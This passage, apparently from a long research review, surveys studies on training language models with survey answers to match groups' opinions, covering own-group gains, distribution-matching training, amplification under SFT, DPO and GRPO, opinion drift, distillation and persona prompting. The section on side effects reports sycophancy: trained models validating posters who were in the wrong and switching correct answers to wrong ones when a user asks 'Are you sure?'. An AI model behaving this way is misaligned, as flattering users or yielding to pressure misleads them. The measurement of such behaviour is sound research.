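| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 points |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 points |
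| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 points |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 points |

The models began closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and the same amount of training roughly doubled the gap, from 5.6 to 11.7 points. Men started slightly ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. People who had never married gained more than people who were married or living with a partner. It is unclear which education and income groups gained most. Repeatedly resampling the test questions did not rule out equal gains, and for education, the group that gained most varied across the four starting models.

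Mode match remained low after training, rising from about 40 to 47 per cent on average across all 13 groups. When a model was trained on 28,170 pairs of replies built from Republicans' answers, its top answer still differed from the Republican majority answer on more than half of the questions left out of its training.

Zhao and colleagues offer several explanations for the unequal gains but tested none of them. For party, they suggest that earlier post-training had already pushed the models toward left-leaning opinions, so training on Republican answers had to work against that lean. For gender, preference training may move models more easily toward some positions than others, regardless of their starting opinions. The size of the majority answer's lead also varies between groups and could affect their gains, as could the differences in unity and starting distance mentioned in the first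 section.

The researchers warn that an unequal gain is not in itself unfair. If Republicans' answers are further from the model's initial answers, or less consistent with one another, the same training will produce a smaller gain for them even though the procedure treats both parties alike. The researchers suggest reporting each group's gain as a diagnostic. That seems sensible, though a developer who promised both parties a model that represents them equally well would still have broken the promise.

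The resampling doesn't cover differences between seeds, because each model was trained only once. The best substitute is agreement among the four starting models. In all four, the gain was larger for Democrats than for Republicans and larger for women than for men. This is some evidence, but if the direction were random, all four would still agree on a given comparison one time in eight. The overall own-group advantage is better supported, since it averages over 52 models for each training method. These results cover only Americans and small models, and Zhao and colleagues make no claim about other countries or larger systems.

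### What else the training changed

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in one side effect, sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Researchers usually attribute it to training on ratings of replies, which can reward agreement. Training on a group's survey answers could also encourage it, because those answers record what one audience would like to hear.

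The researchers measured it in seven ways. Three measures use posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every post used, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for validation (how strongly it affirms the poster), indirectness (how much it hedges) and framing (how fully it accepts the poster's account). The other four measures use questions with known answers. Two track how the model's accuracy changes when the user first states a belief about the answer, and two track what happens when the user responds "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" No prompt named a group, and the models trained with SFT or DPO had no persona prompt, so differences between them should reflect their training.

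Under DPO, validation rose after training on Democrats' answers and fell by about as much after training on Republicans', ending at averages of 2.93 and 2.66 respectively. The rise appeared in three of the four starting models and the fall in all four. When challenged, models trained on Democrats' answers changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10 per cent of questions, compared with 13 per cent for models trained on Republicans' answers.

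The researchers shuffled the group labels on their results 5,000 times to test which of the seven measures varied with the group more than chance would explain. The group accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in validation, compared with 18 per cent with shuffled labels. The two measures based on the "Are you sure?" challenge also passed this test, but the other four did not.

It's doubtful that the change in validation is sycophancy. One author had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, then clashed with his supervisor over a lunch break. The OLMo model trained on Democrats' answers replied that he was not the bad guy, while the one trained on Republicans' answers focused on workplace policies. The closest question in their training data asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family. Most Democrats answered yes and most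 Republicans answered no. A model that has learned to put family before work will side with this author even if it is no more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that finding a similar training question doesn't prove that it caused the reply.

A single sycophancy score would have hidden most of these changes. The rise and fall in validation almost cancel when averaged over the two parties. Changes also offset each other within a single model, because training on Democrats' answers raised validation but made the models less inclined to accept the author's framing. Across all the models, the average of the seven changes was about twice as large when the researchers ignored direction as when they let rises and falls cancel. For 9 of the 52 models trained with DPO, the overall average moved by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, although at least one measure moved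 by more than one.

SFT had a much larger effect on style. It made all 52 models trained with it less indirect, by more than one point on the five-point scale. This probably has little to do with opinions, since it happened whichever group's answers the model learned. The automated check had removed every hedging reply from the training data, and SFT taught the models to write like the remaining replies. Models trained with DPO stayed close to the starting models on all three style measures, yet they gained more mode match than the SFT models in 83 per cent of the matched pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference copy kept the models' style close to the original.

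### One model for many groups

Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on majority answers, so the models could not learn how divided a group is. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to predict the whole opinion distribution of any group named in the prompt.

The SubPOP dataset has 3,362 questions. The 3,229 used for training come from Pew polls that are not in OpinionQA, and each appears with the opinion distributions of 22 groups, including Southerners, Hindus, women and people with incomes under $30,000. That makes about 70,000 question-group pairs. The other 133 questions are for testing and come from the General Social Survey, a survey by a different organisation, NORC at the University of Chicago.

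Each training prompt states the group and then asks the question. The model's probabilities for the option letters are its prediction, and training minimises

average over questions q and groups g of KL(p_H ‖ p_θ),

where p_H is the distribution of the group's real answers and p_θ is the model's. KL is the same divergence that appears inside the Jensen-Shannon score. In this direction it heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to an answer many people chose.

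Suh and colleagues' loss can favour a different model than training on majority answers would. In the earlier example, the group splits 55, 25 and 20 per cent. Suppose one model predicts 90/5/5 and another predicts 38/40/22. With the majority answer, "a lot", as the target, the SFT loss is 0.11 for the first model and 0.97 for the second, so training would favour the first. Suh and colleagues' loss is 0.41 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so training would favour the second, even though its top answer is wrong.

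Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on either groups' majority answers or their full answer distributions. Before training, the model's predictions were an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 from the groups' real answers on OpinionQA. Training on majority answers reduced the distance only to 0.163, while training on full distributions reduced it to 0.106.

### New questions and new groups

The main test used four pretrained models with no post-training. The table gives the distance between predicted and real answers, averaged over questions and groups, so lower is better. Both the "before" and "after" figures are for prompts that name the group.

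| Model | OpinionQA before | After | General Social Survey before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Predicting an even split between the options gives a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA, so the smallest model was barely better than that before training. Resampling the people who took the survey gives a distance of 0.031, which is about the lowest we could expect from any prediction. In the table, training reduced the distance by 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and by 39 to 42 per cent on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues claim reductions of up to 46 per cent in their abstract, which is more than the table shows.

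This test of new questions is harder than Zhao and colleagues', because the training data left out whole polls and the General Social Survey's questions came from another organisation. The gains still varied with the subject. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell by two thirds on a poll about trust in science, which was close in subject to several training polls. It fell by only a quarter, from 0.191 to 0.145, on a poll about guns, because no training poll was devoted to that subject. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, the distance on the guns poll fell more, from 0.134 to 0.084.

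Suh and colleagues also tested groups that were missing from the training data. They measured how much training closed the gap between the untrained model's distance from a group's answers and the resampling floor. Training closed 47 per cent of the gap on average for the 22 training groups, and 45 per cent for four age groups, although the training data contained no age groups. It helped least with people of "other" race (28 per cent) and Orthodox Christians (30 per cent).

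Such similar gains for new groups have two possible explanations. The model may have learned to make better use of information from pretraining about how particular groups, such as older Americans, think. Or it may have learned how Americans in general answer polls, which would improve its predictions for every group regardless of the label. The matched model solves this same problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and here the researcher can solve it by swapping the label. If the model uses the label, college graduates' real answers should be closer to its prediction for college graduates than to its prediction for people who didn't finish high school.

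Suh and colleagues ran this check for education, age, party, race and ideology. Before training, the label made no systematic difference to the model's errors. After training, the errors grew as the group in the prompt became less like the group whose answers served as the target, which matches the human pattern. The trained model therefore uses the label, which not every model does. *Readable, Faithful, Used* reports that replacing a person's whole demographic description under ordinary prompting moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. Suh and colleagues' experiment shows that the model does better with a group's own label, but they present the result as heat maps and don't say how much of the overall improvement disappears with the wrong one.

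### Predicting a group is different from sharing its views

Suppose the developer in the first section used this method to train a model on survey answers from the town and many others, with each town's answers labelled. The model might predict very well what the town's residents think about a new tax. But if a user asked what to think about the tax without including a label, the training would not favour the residents' answer over any other town's.

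This follows from how the data are arranged. In SubPOP, each question appears with 22 labels, each with its own target distribution, and the targets for Democrats and Republicans often push the model in opposite directions. The model can fit them all only by making its answer depend on the label. Zhao and colleagues' training data has no labels, and each question always comes with the same group's answer, so the model has to change its default answer. Suh and colleagues name a group in every test prompt, so they never measure the default.

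A researcher can ask a model to play individual respondents, collect many separate answers, and combine them into a distribution for a population, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls emulation. To get a particular group's distribution this way, the researcher still has to name the group in the prompt.

Dierking and colleagues' experiment on Pew questions shows most directly that training a model to give one group's answers can make it worse at answering as whichever group it is asked to represent. The researchers measured the models' default answers and also asked the models to answer as a member of each of the two groups. They counted a question as a success only if the model gave the right answer for both. The untrained model succeeded on 46 per cent of the political questions. After training on one group's answers, it succeeded on only 31 per cent, because it now tended to give that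 group's answer whichever group it was supposed to represent.

The researchers then trained the same models a little more, using only questions that ask which of two answers fits which group. The models' success at answering as either group rose to 66 per cent, and they still gave their own group's answer by default on 90 per cent of questions. So a model can keep the opinions of very liberal Democrats as its default and still answer correctly for very conservative Republicans when asked. Dierking and colleagues caution that, in their main experiment, prompts asking a model to identify a group's answer closely resemble prompts asking it to give that answer, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

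A company that wants to pilot a survey needs a model that predicts answers accurately, whether or not the model gives those answers as its own. The town's developer wants a chatbot that gives the residents' answer even when nobody has mentioned the town. To test for this, the developer would have to ask questions that don't mention the town, because a model can predict the residents' answers perfectly and still disagree with them when a user asks for its own view.

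## How does the mix of opinions in the training data shape the shift, and does the shift last?

Zhao and colleagues trained each model on the answers of a single group, but public surveys usually mix several groups' opinions, in proportions that depend on who took part. If 70 per cent of the answers come from one side of a dispute, the developer might hope for a model that takes that side about 70 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues found that, on questions covered in training, models usually took the larger group's side more often than it appeared in the data. Further training can undo such a shift, but how easily depends on the method.

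Kai Chen and colleagues asked in 2024 how susceptible language models are to ideological manipulation. Liu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the make-up of fine-tuning data can shape a model's values. In their own newer experiment, they change the mix of opinions step by step and compare several training methods on the same data.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

The experiment uses three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers kept OpinionQA questions that have two to five ordered options and on which the two groups' majority answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This rule drops a question if one group's majority answer is "very good" and the other's is "somewhat good", which probably explains much of why they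 kept far fewer questions for Democrats and Republicans than Zhao and colleagues did.

They trained on half of the questions (100 on party, 78 on education and 52 on religion) and kept the other half for testing. They used 25 rewordings of each question, which gave 2,500 examples for party. They made eleven versions of each dataset, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same across the eleven versions, so any two models trained on them are matched in the sense of the first section.

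The experiments started from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each was trained in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture being tested. Earlier stages used an even split, so the last stage usually began with a model that favoured neither group.

In SFT, the mixture determines which group's answer the model is trained to imitate. In DPO, every example contains both groups' answers, and the mixture determines which one is labeled as chosen. In GRPO, the model produces eight answers to a question, and a draw weighted by the mixture determines which group's answer is rewarded that time.

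### The amplification score

The agreement score, defined in the second section, is the first group's share of the answers that match either group. Liu and colleagues compare it with p, the first group's share of the training examples:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5,

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5.

In a hypothetical case, 70 per cent of the training data comes from group 1. On a test of 150 questions, the trained model gives group 1's majority answer 120 times, group 2's 20 times and some other answer 10 times. Its agreement score leaves out the 10 other answers, so it is 120/140, or 0.857. Its amplification score is 0.857 − 0.7 = 0.157, which is positive because the model favours group 1 more strongly than its training data did.

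A model can have a negative amplification score and still favour group 1. If the same model had an agreement score of 0.6, for example, its amplification would be −0.1. Amplification also has a maximum, which is 0.3 when 70 per cent of the data comes from one group and 0.25, or 25 points, when averaged over the eight uneven mixtures between 10 and 90 per cent.

### Stronger than the data on covered questions, weaker on new ones

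The table gives the amplification score in points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the score was positive for 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and sequence. It was lowest in the two sequences that end in GRPO. The last two rows use the same methods but differ in the order of the later stages, and this made a large difference to the score.

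On questions the training data didn't cover, the models still moved toward the larger group, but less. Most of the movement came as the first group's share rose from 30 to 70 per cent, and the agreement score levelled off outside that range. Replacing a 70 per cent majority with a unanimous dataset would therefore change the model's answers to these questions very little.

The shift carried over to new questions better for party and religion than for education. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned by how far its agreement score was from 0.5. A model that followed its data exactly would have an average strength of 0.27 over the eleven mixtures. On questions the training data didn't cover, the averages were 0.19 to 0.26 for party and about 0.20 for religion, but only 0.09 to 0.14 for education. Perhaps a party's opinions on one subject predict its opinions on others better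 than college graduates' opinions do. Party also produced the largest own-group advantage in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Amplification mostly disappeared when the models were trained to reason before answering, using 60 to 120 words of reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote in support of each target answer. Their agreement scores on covered questions stayed close to the proportions in the data. The models still learned the larger group's leaning, but their opinions shifted less on uncovered questions.

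The researchers repeated the party experiment with two more seeds, so these results depend less on chance than those from a single run. The standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was typically between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the model and the sequence. Amplification also persisted when they mixed in five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example, updated all the weights instead of a small added set, or started from models that had already undergone post-training.

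Reversing the order of the options changed the results much more, and in most cases it reversed the effect of the mixture on the agreement score. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. Evangelicals' majority answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of the covered religion questions, so a model that had learned only to pick high numbers would agree with them that often. A learned preference for certain numbers may also have caused some of the shift on uncovered questions.

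### Why the methods differ

Liu and colleagues trace the difference between DPO and GRPO to what each method rewards. DPO always makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the model would say by itself. GRPO samples eight answers and calculates each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by the standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage. Because GRPO compares the answers with each other, near-identical answers provide little training signal. DPO makes models confident in one answer, so a GRPO stage that follows it has less variety to learn from and changes the model less. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it separately.

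The loss functions also show why SFT and DPO respond differently to a divided dataset. Suppose a share q of the examples on a question favours group 1's answer, y₁, and the rest favour group 2's, y₂. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives y₁ a probability of q, and so reproduces the split. In DPO, the loss for a pair that favours y₁ is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

m = β × [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂))].

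Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the copy holds the model back. A pair that favours y₂ has −m in place of m. The average loss is lowest when σ(m) = q, which means that

odds of y₁ over y₂ after training = odds before training × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. With 70 per cent of the pairs favouring y₁, the odds would then be multiplied by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Real training may stop well before the lowest loss, but DPO pushes the model toward near certainty when only a moderate majority of pairs favours one answer. With an even split the factor is 1, so the odds don't change.

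The amplification score used for the SFT result can be high even when a model matches its training data exactly. A model that gave group 1's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would match the data, but that answer would always be its top answer. Its agreement score would therefore be 1 and its amplification 0.3, the highest possible.

To check whether amplification comes only from counting top answers, Liu and colleagues recalculated it using the full distributions of the models and groups. The scores fell, most for SFT, but stayed positive. This check is weaker than it looks because it compares the model with the groups' real distributions, which are close together on many questions. For example, if group 1 splits 55 to 45 on a two-option question and group 2 splits 45 to 55, a model that puts 70 per cent on group 1's answer still gets the maximum agreement of 1, even though it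 leans further that way than group 1 does. A more direct check would compare p with the average probability that the model gives to group 1's answer.

After training on an even mixture of opinions, models trained with SFT and then DPO favoured one side of each question, while those trained with SFT alone spread their probability more evenly. The researchers' confidence measure is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly over all of them. SFT models scored below 0.25, models trained with SFT and then DPO scored about 0.7, and those that went on to GRPO scored over 0.9. An even split between two answers scores at most 0.57, even on a question with five options, so the scores of the models trained with DPO are too high to come from an even split.

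For SFT, then, much of the amplification may come from looking only at the model's most probable answer. The amplification still matters for a chatbot that always gives that answer, but it matters less for predicting a poll.

### Disagreement inside one group

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement within a group. If 70 per cent of a town's residents prefer one reply and 30 per cent another, the town's data contain conflicting pairs. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studied how DPO handles such pairs.

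The researchers used GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa had answered. GPT-3.5 turned each question into short conversations, with a reply for each possible opinion. For each training pair, the researchers sampled the chosen reply's opinion from the country's real answers and picked the rejected reply's opinion at random, so the country's most common opinion was chosen most often.

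They then tracked the margin m, which should rise as a model learns to prefer the chosen reply. It rose for pairs whose chosen reply expressed the most common opinion. For pairs whose chosen reply expressed the least common one, it was negative and kept falling, so the model was learning to disfavour the chosen replies. DPO treats all the pairs as evidence of one shared preference, so conflicting pairs partly cancel and the majority's preference prevails.

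Yao and colleagues' alternative, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), separates the choice of an opinion from the writing of the reply. The model first produces a label for one of six opinion categories, most of them degrees of agreement, and then a reply that expresses that opinion:

p(reply | question) = Σ p(opinion | question) × p(reply | opinion, question),

where the sum runs over the possible opinions. To train the first factor, the method minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the labels and the country's answers, much as Suh and colleagues did with option letters. It trains the second factor with DPO, but with the chosen opinion already in the text before the reply. Two respondents who disagree then no longer pull the model in opposite directions, because their pairs follow different opinions.

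For Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models tested, the average Jensen-Shannon distances from each country's answers were as follows. Lower is better.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The DPO models were much further from each country's distribution than the SFT models, and the GDPO models were closest. The ranking was the same for the smaller model, GPT-2 Large. When Yao and colleagues trained with each half of GDPO alone, matching the distribution narrowed the gap substantially, but DPO on replies that follow an opinion did not. Most of the benefit in this table therefore comes from training the model on the group's full distribution.

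The replies did not always express the opinion the model had just picked. GPT-4o judged that 58 per cent of the GDPO model's replies for the United States did so, compared with 47 per cent for both SFT and DPO. A user who sees only the replies would therefore see a different mix of opinions from the one in the table.

GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and data that pairs each reply with a stated opinion, which most collections of chatbot ratings lack. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest using software that detects a text's stance to supply the missing opinions. Both models tested were small and old even in 2024. The main comparison measures each model only against its own country, so it can't show whether there is an own-group advantage.

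### Which training stage moves opinions

In the experiments so far, the two replies in a preference pair expressed different opinions by design. Developers usually train on general-purpose data, in which both replies may express the same opinion. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when models' opinions changed during training on such data.

The researchers adapted 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people from 75 countries had with chatbots. At regular points in training, each model wrote five replies to every question, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

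Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset, although neither of the two datasets was designed to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72 per cent of its relevant examples were neutral. After training on it, a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights gave neutral replies about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and answers, and 67 per cent of its relevant examples were supportive. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

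The researchers then continued training on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the model against a reward model and penalises it for moving far from its starting point, and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. They report minimal changes in stance. This is true for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points on UltraFeedback, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20, which is hard to call minimal beside the 38 points from SFT.

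Bhatia and colleagues found that the data probably explained the smaller movement. The chosen and rejected replies usually took similar stances and differed more in style or length, so the pairs provided little information about which opinion to prefer. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained once with the supporting replies as the chosen ones and once with the opposing replies as the chosen ones.

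With these clearer pairs, the algorithms shifted the model by very different amounts. On immigration, when the supporting replies were chosen, DPO raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's support by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing replies were chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had left it with little probability on opposing stances. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the starting point, and they found larger shifts when they weakened that penalty. They argue that SimPO stops pushing once the chosen reply leads by a fixed margin.

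The stances in this experiment came from a language model rather than a group of people, so the results are about training methods, not own-group advantage. But they suggest that a developer could train a model on a town's ratings with DPO and see little change in its opinions because the replies the residents compared took the same stance. They also suggest that the SFT data could give the model opinions that nobody in the town holds.

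### What it takes to undo a shift

Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could make a model that had adopted one group's opinions match both groups equally often. They first trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, one on each of the eleven party mixtures. The copies' agreement scores with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on each of the eleven mixtures and tested it on the covered questions.

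More SFT could bring every copy to neutral. The agreement score crossed 0.5 when Democrats' answers made up between 40 and 60 per cent of the new data, however lopsided the copy had been. The copy trained only on Republicans' answers allows a comparison with the other methods. The table counts a model as neutral if its agreement score is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Further training | Still leans Republican | Neutral | Leans Democratic |
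|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0–40% Democrats' answers | 50% | 60–100% |
| DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| GRPO | 0–100% | never | never |

The DPO row fits the formula above. If the starting model prefers the Republicans' answer by odds of about 1,000 to 1, the new data must multiply the odds for the Democrats' answer by 1,000 to make the two equally likely. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of Democrats' to Republicans' answers in the data to the tenth power, so a ratio of about two to one is enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A balanced dataset would leave the odds unchanged.

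GRPO failed on this copy even when it rewarded only the Democrats' answers. The copy almost never produced a Democratic answer, so its eight attempts would usually all have received no reward, and none would have had an advantage over the others. GRPO did a little better in the other direction. It brought the copy trained only on Democrats' answers to neutral when at least 80 per cent of the new rewards went to Republicans' answers, but never made it lean Republican.

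Sequences with both DPO and GRPO preserved more of the original leaning. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen3 copies and 8 of the OLMo 2 copies could not reach equal agreement, whatever mixture they were trained on. With DPO last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. This may be partly because these copies had already trained on their original mixture twice before the researchers tried to change them, first with SFT and then with whichever of DPO and GRPO came first.

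SFT followed by DPO and GRPO amplifies the leaning in the current data only a little, but it can still make an old leaning hard to remove. Liu and colleagues conclude that SFT, alone or followed by DPO, gives the most predictable control over a model's leaning, although it also produces some of the strongest amplification. A developer could use SFT to correct a model's leaning, but would need to choose the mix of opinions in the new data carefully, since a small imbalance can create a new leaning.

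### How earlier training affects stability

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily their answers change again. Liu and colleagues pushed 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which had different training histories, each toward the group it agreed with less. Some methods changed only the prompt's wording, one adjusted the model's internal activity while it answered, and others changed its weights.

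Models that acquired a clear leaning in their first stage of training generally resisted the prompts better than models whose first stage was balanced, even when later stages gave them similar final leanings. Changes to the weights had more effect on models whose later training had altered their first leaning. In Qwen3, for example, a small amount of further training flipped 55 per cent of the relevant answers in these models, compared with 20 per cent in models that had kept their first leaning. Both patterns appeared in all three base models, but the effect of adjusting internal activity varied among them.

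One of the weight changes halved the effect of the last training stage, so it unsurprisingly restored part of what came before. The result for further training is more informative, because it suggests that a developer who corrects a model late in training should retest it after every later update. An agreement score near 0.5 doesn't show how durable the correction is.

### Passing opinions on through unrelated tasks

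Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether students also pick up the teacher's opinions when the questions aren't about opinions. For each pair of groups and each training sequence, they chose two Llama 3.1 8B teachers, one leaning toward each group. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained three smaller models on those answers.

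The researchers asked the students the opinion questions and compared each pair of students whose teachers leaned in opposite directions. Both students in a pair started from the same model and had the same task questions, so the difference in their agreement scores should come from the teachers.

| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
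| Student: Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student: Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student: OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, pair of groups, task and training sequence. This consistency is the best evidence for the effect, because the gaps are small. On covered questions, the students' gaps were 2 to 9 per cent as large as the teachers'. Each test had only 52 to 100 questions, so a gap of 3 or 4 points is a difference of a few questions at most.

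Some of the transfer could have come from option numbers. The common-sense test has two numbered options, and the teachers picked "1" between 13 and 95 per cent of the time, though it was correct on 51 per cent of the questions. A student could have copied its teacher's preference for one number and then favoured that number on the opinion test. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because the gap also appeared after training on the general-knowledge test, which uses letters, and on the mathematics test, where the teachers wrote out their solutions.

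Other researchers have found similar transfers, which they call subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, described in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers prompt a teacher model to love something, such as owls or a particular politician. They then have the teacher continue sequences of numbers or chess moves, and filter out anything that refers to what it was prompted to love. A student model is trained on what is left, and a control student is trained in the same way on the output of a model that had no such prompt.

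According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when the student and teacher come from the same model, but it can occur between different models if the questions cover a wide enough range of subjects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the student with the largest gap on covered questions was OLMo 2, which is from a different family than the Llama teachers. They advise developers to test both teacher and student for opinions, and not to assume that a model's answers are neutral because the questions are.

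## Can a description of the group, or a few of its answers, do the work of training?

Training on survey answers requires hundreds of answers from each group and produces a separate set of weights for each one. A developer can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and either name the group in the prompt or supply a small sample of its answers. Either method can bring the model's predictions closer to the group's real answers, but in several experiments much of the improvement depended little on which group it was.

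The own-group advantage can be measured for prompts as well as for training. A researcher would give a model one prompt that names group A and another that names group B, then score both sets of responses against A's answers. Most of the experiments below instead compare a prompted model with the same model unprompted, which has the same weakness as comparing a model before and after training.

### Naming the group

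Santurkar and colleagues tested all three formats of their persona prompt (a survey answer, a short biography and an instruction to pretend) on models available in 2023, using 22 groups and 500 of OpinionQA's most contentious questions. Every model except ada moved modestly closer to the groups in its prompts. The gains were usually about the same size for every group, so a model that had been closer to some groups than to others remained so.

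Even these gains are probably too high, because the researchers used whichever of the three formats scored best on each question. Suppose the formats score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on every question, in an order that varies at random, and the unprompted model always scores 0.75. Each format then averages 0.75, the same as no prompt, but picking the best one for each question gives 0.80. Picking this way would also raise every group's score by a similar amount, as happened here.

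Durmus and colleagues added "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" to GlobalOpinionQA questions, naming one of six countries each time. When the prompt named China or Russia, the answers from Anthropic's model became most similar to those of people in that country.

The averages hide some large errors. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, adding Russia to the prompt moved the model from an answer that was too permissive for Russia to one that was much too strict. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. The unprompted model put 0.8 per cent on that answer. With Russia in the prompt, it put 73.9 per cent on that answer and only 0.5 per cent on "morally acceptable", which 42.1 per cent of Russians chose. The model's explanation cited Orthodox Christian morality and traditional family values.

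### Asking in the group's language

Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and found that the language alone did not bring out the opinions of the people who speak it. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. In Turkey, 57 per cent of respondents said that the government should be able to stop people calling for violent protests. The model gave the same answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but chose free speech when asked in Turkish.

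In 2025, Liu, Kaneko and Chu got a different result with eight newer models, eight languages and ten countries. They used the World Values Survey's own translations and included only countries where the survey used a single language. The table shows the average similarity scores for China and Germany on the Wasserstein-based measure.

| Prompt | China, asked in English | China, asked in Chinese | Germany, asked in English | Germany, asked in German |
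|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, with five sample questions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

The five sample questions came with the country's real opinion distributions. For both countries, switching languages without naming the country had about the same effect as naming it in English. Across all models, countries and prompts, the country's own language gave a higher score than English in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

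The two results conflict less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues mainly asked which country the answers resembled most, and a model's similarity score with China can rise from 0.81 to 0.84 while its score with the United States stays higher. The newer experiment also asked models to write out percentages, while the older one used the probabilities of option letters. But Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared each country's language only with English. To find out whether Chinese brings out Chinese opinions in particular, they would also have to ask in German and compare those answers with Chinese opinions.

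### When almost any label would help

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) looked more closely at why a label changes a score. They used models as judges, in place of people, to rate how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from 971 people who reported their gender, age, race and education.

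The 23 judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Eleven were base models and twelve were post-trained. For each text, the researchers measured how closely a judge's distribution matched a group's real ratings, with and without a line in the prompt describing the group.

The label improved 10 of the 11 base models, though only by 0.014 on average. Of the 12 post-trained judges, it improved five, made no difference to two and made five worse. The average effect on these judges was close to zero, but results were much worse for some groups than for others. On offensiveness, telling a judge to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the fall for Black women was 0.087.

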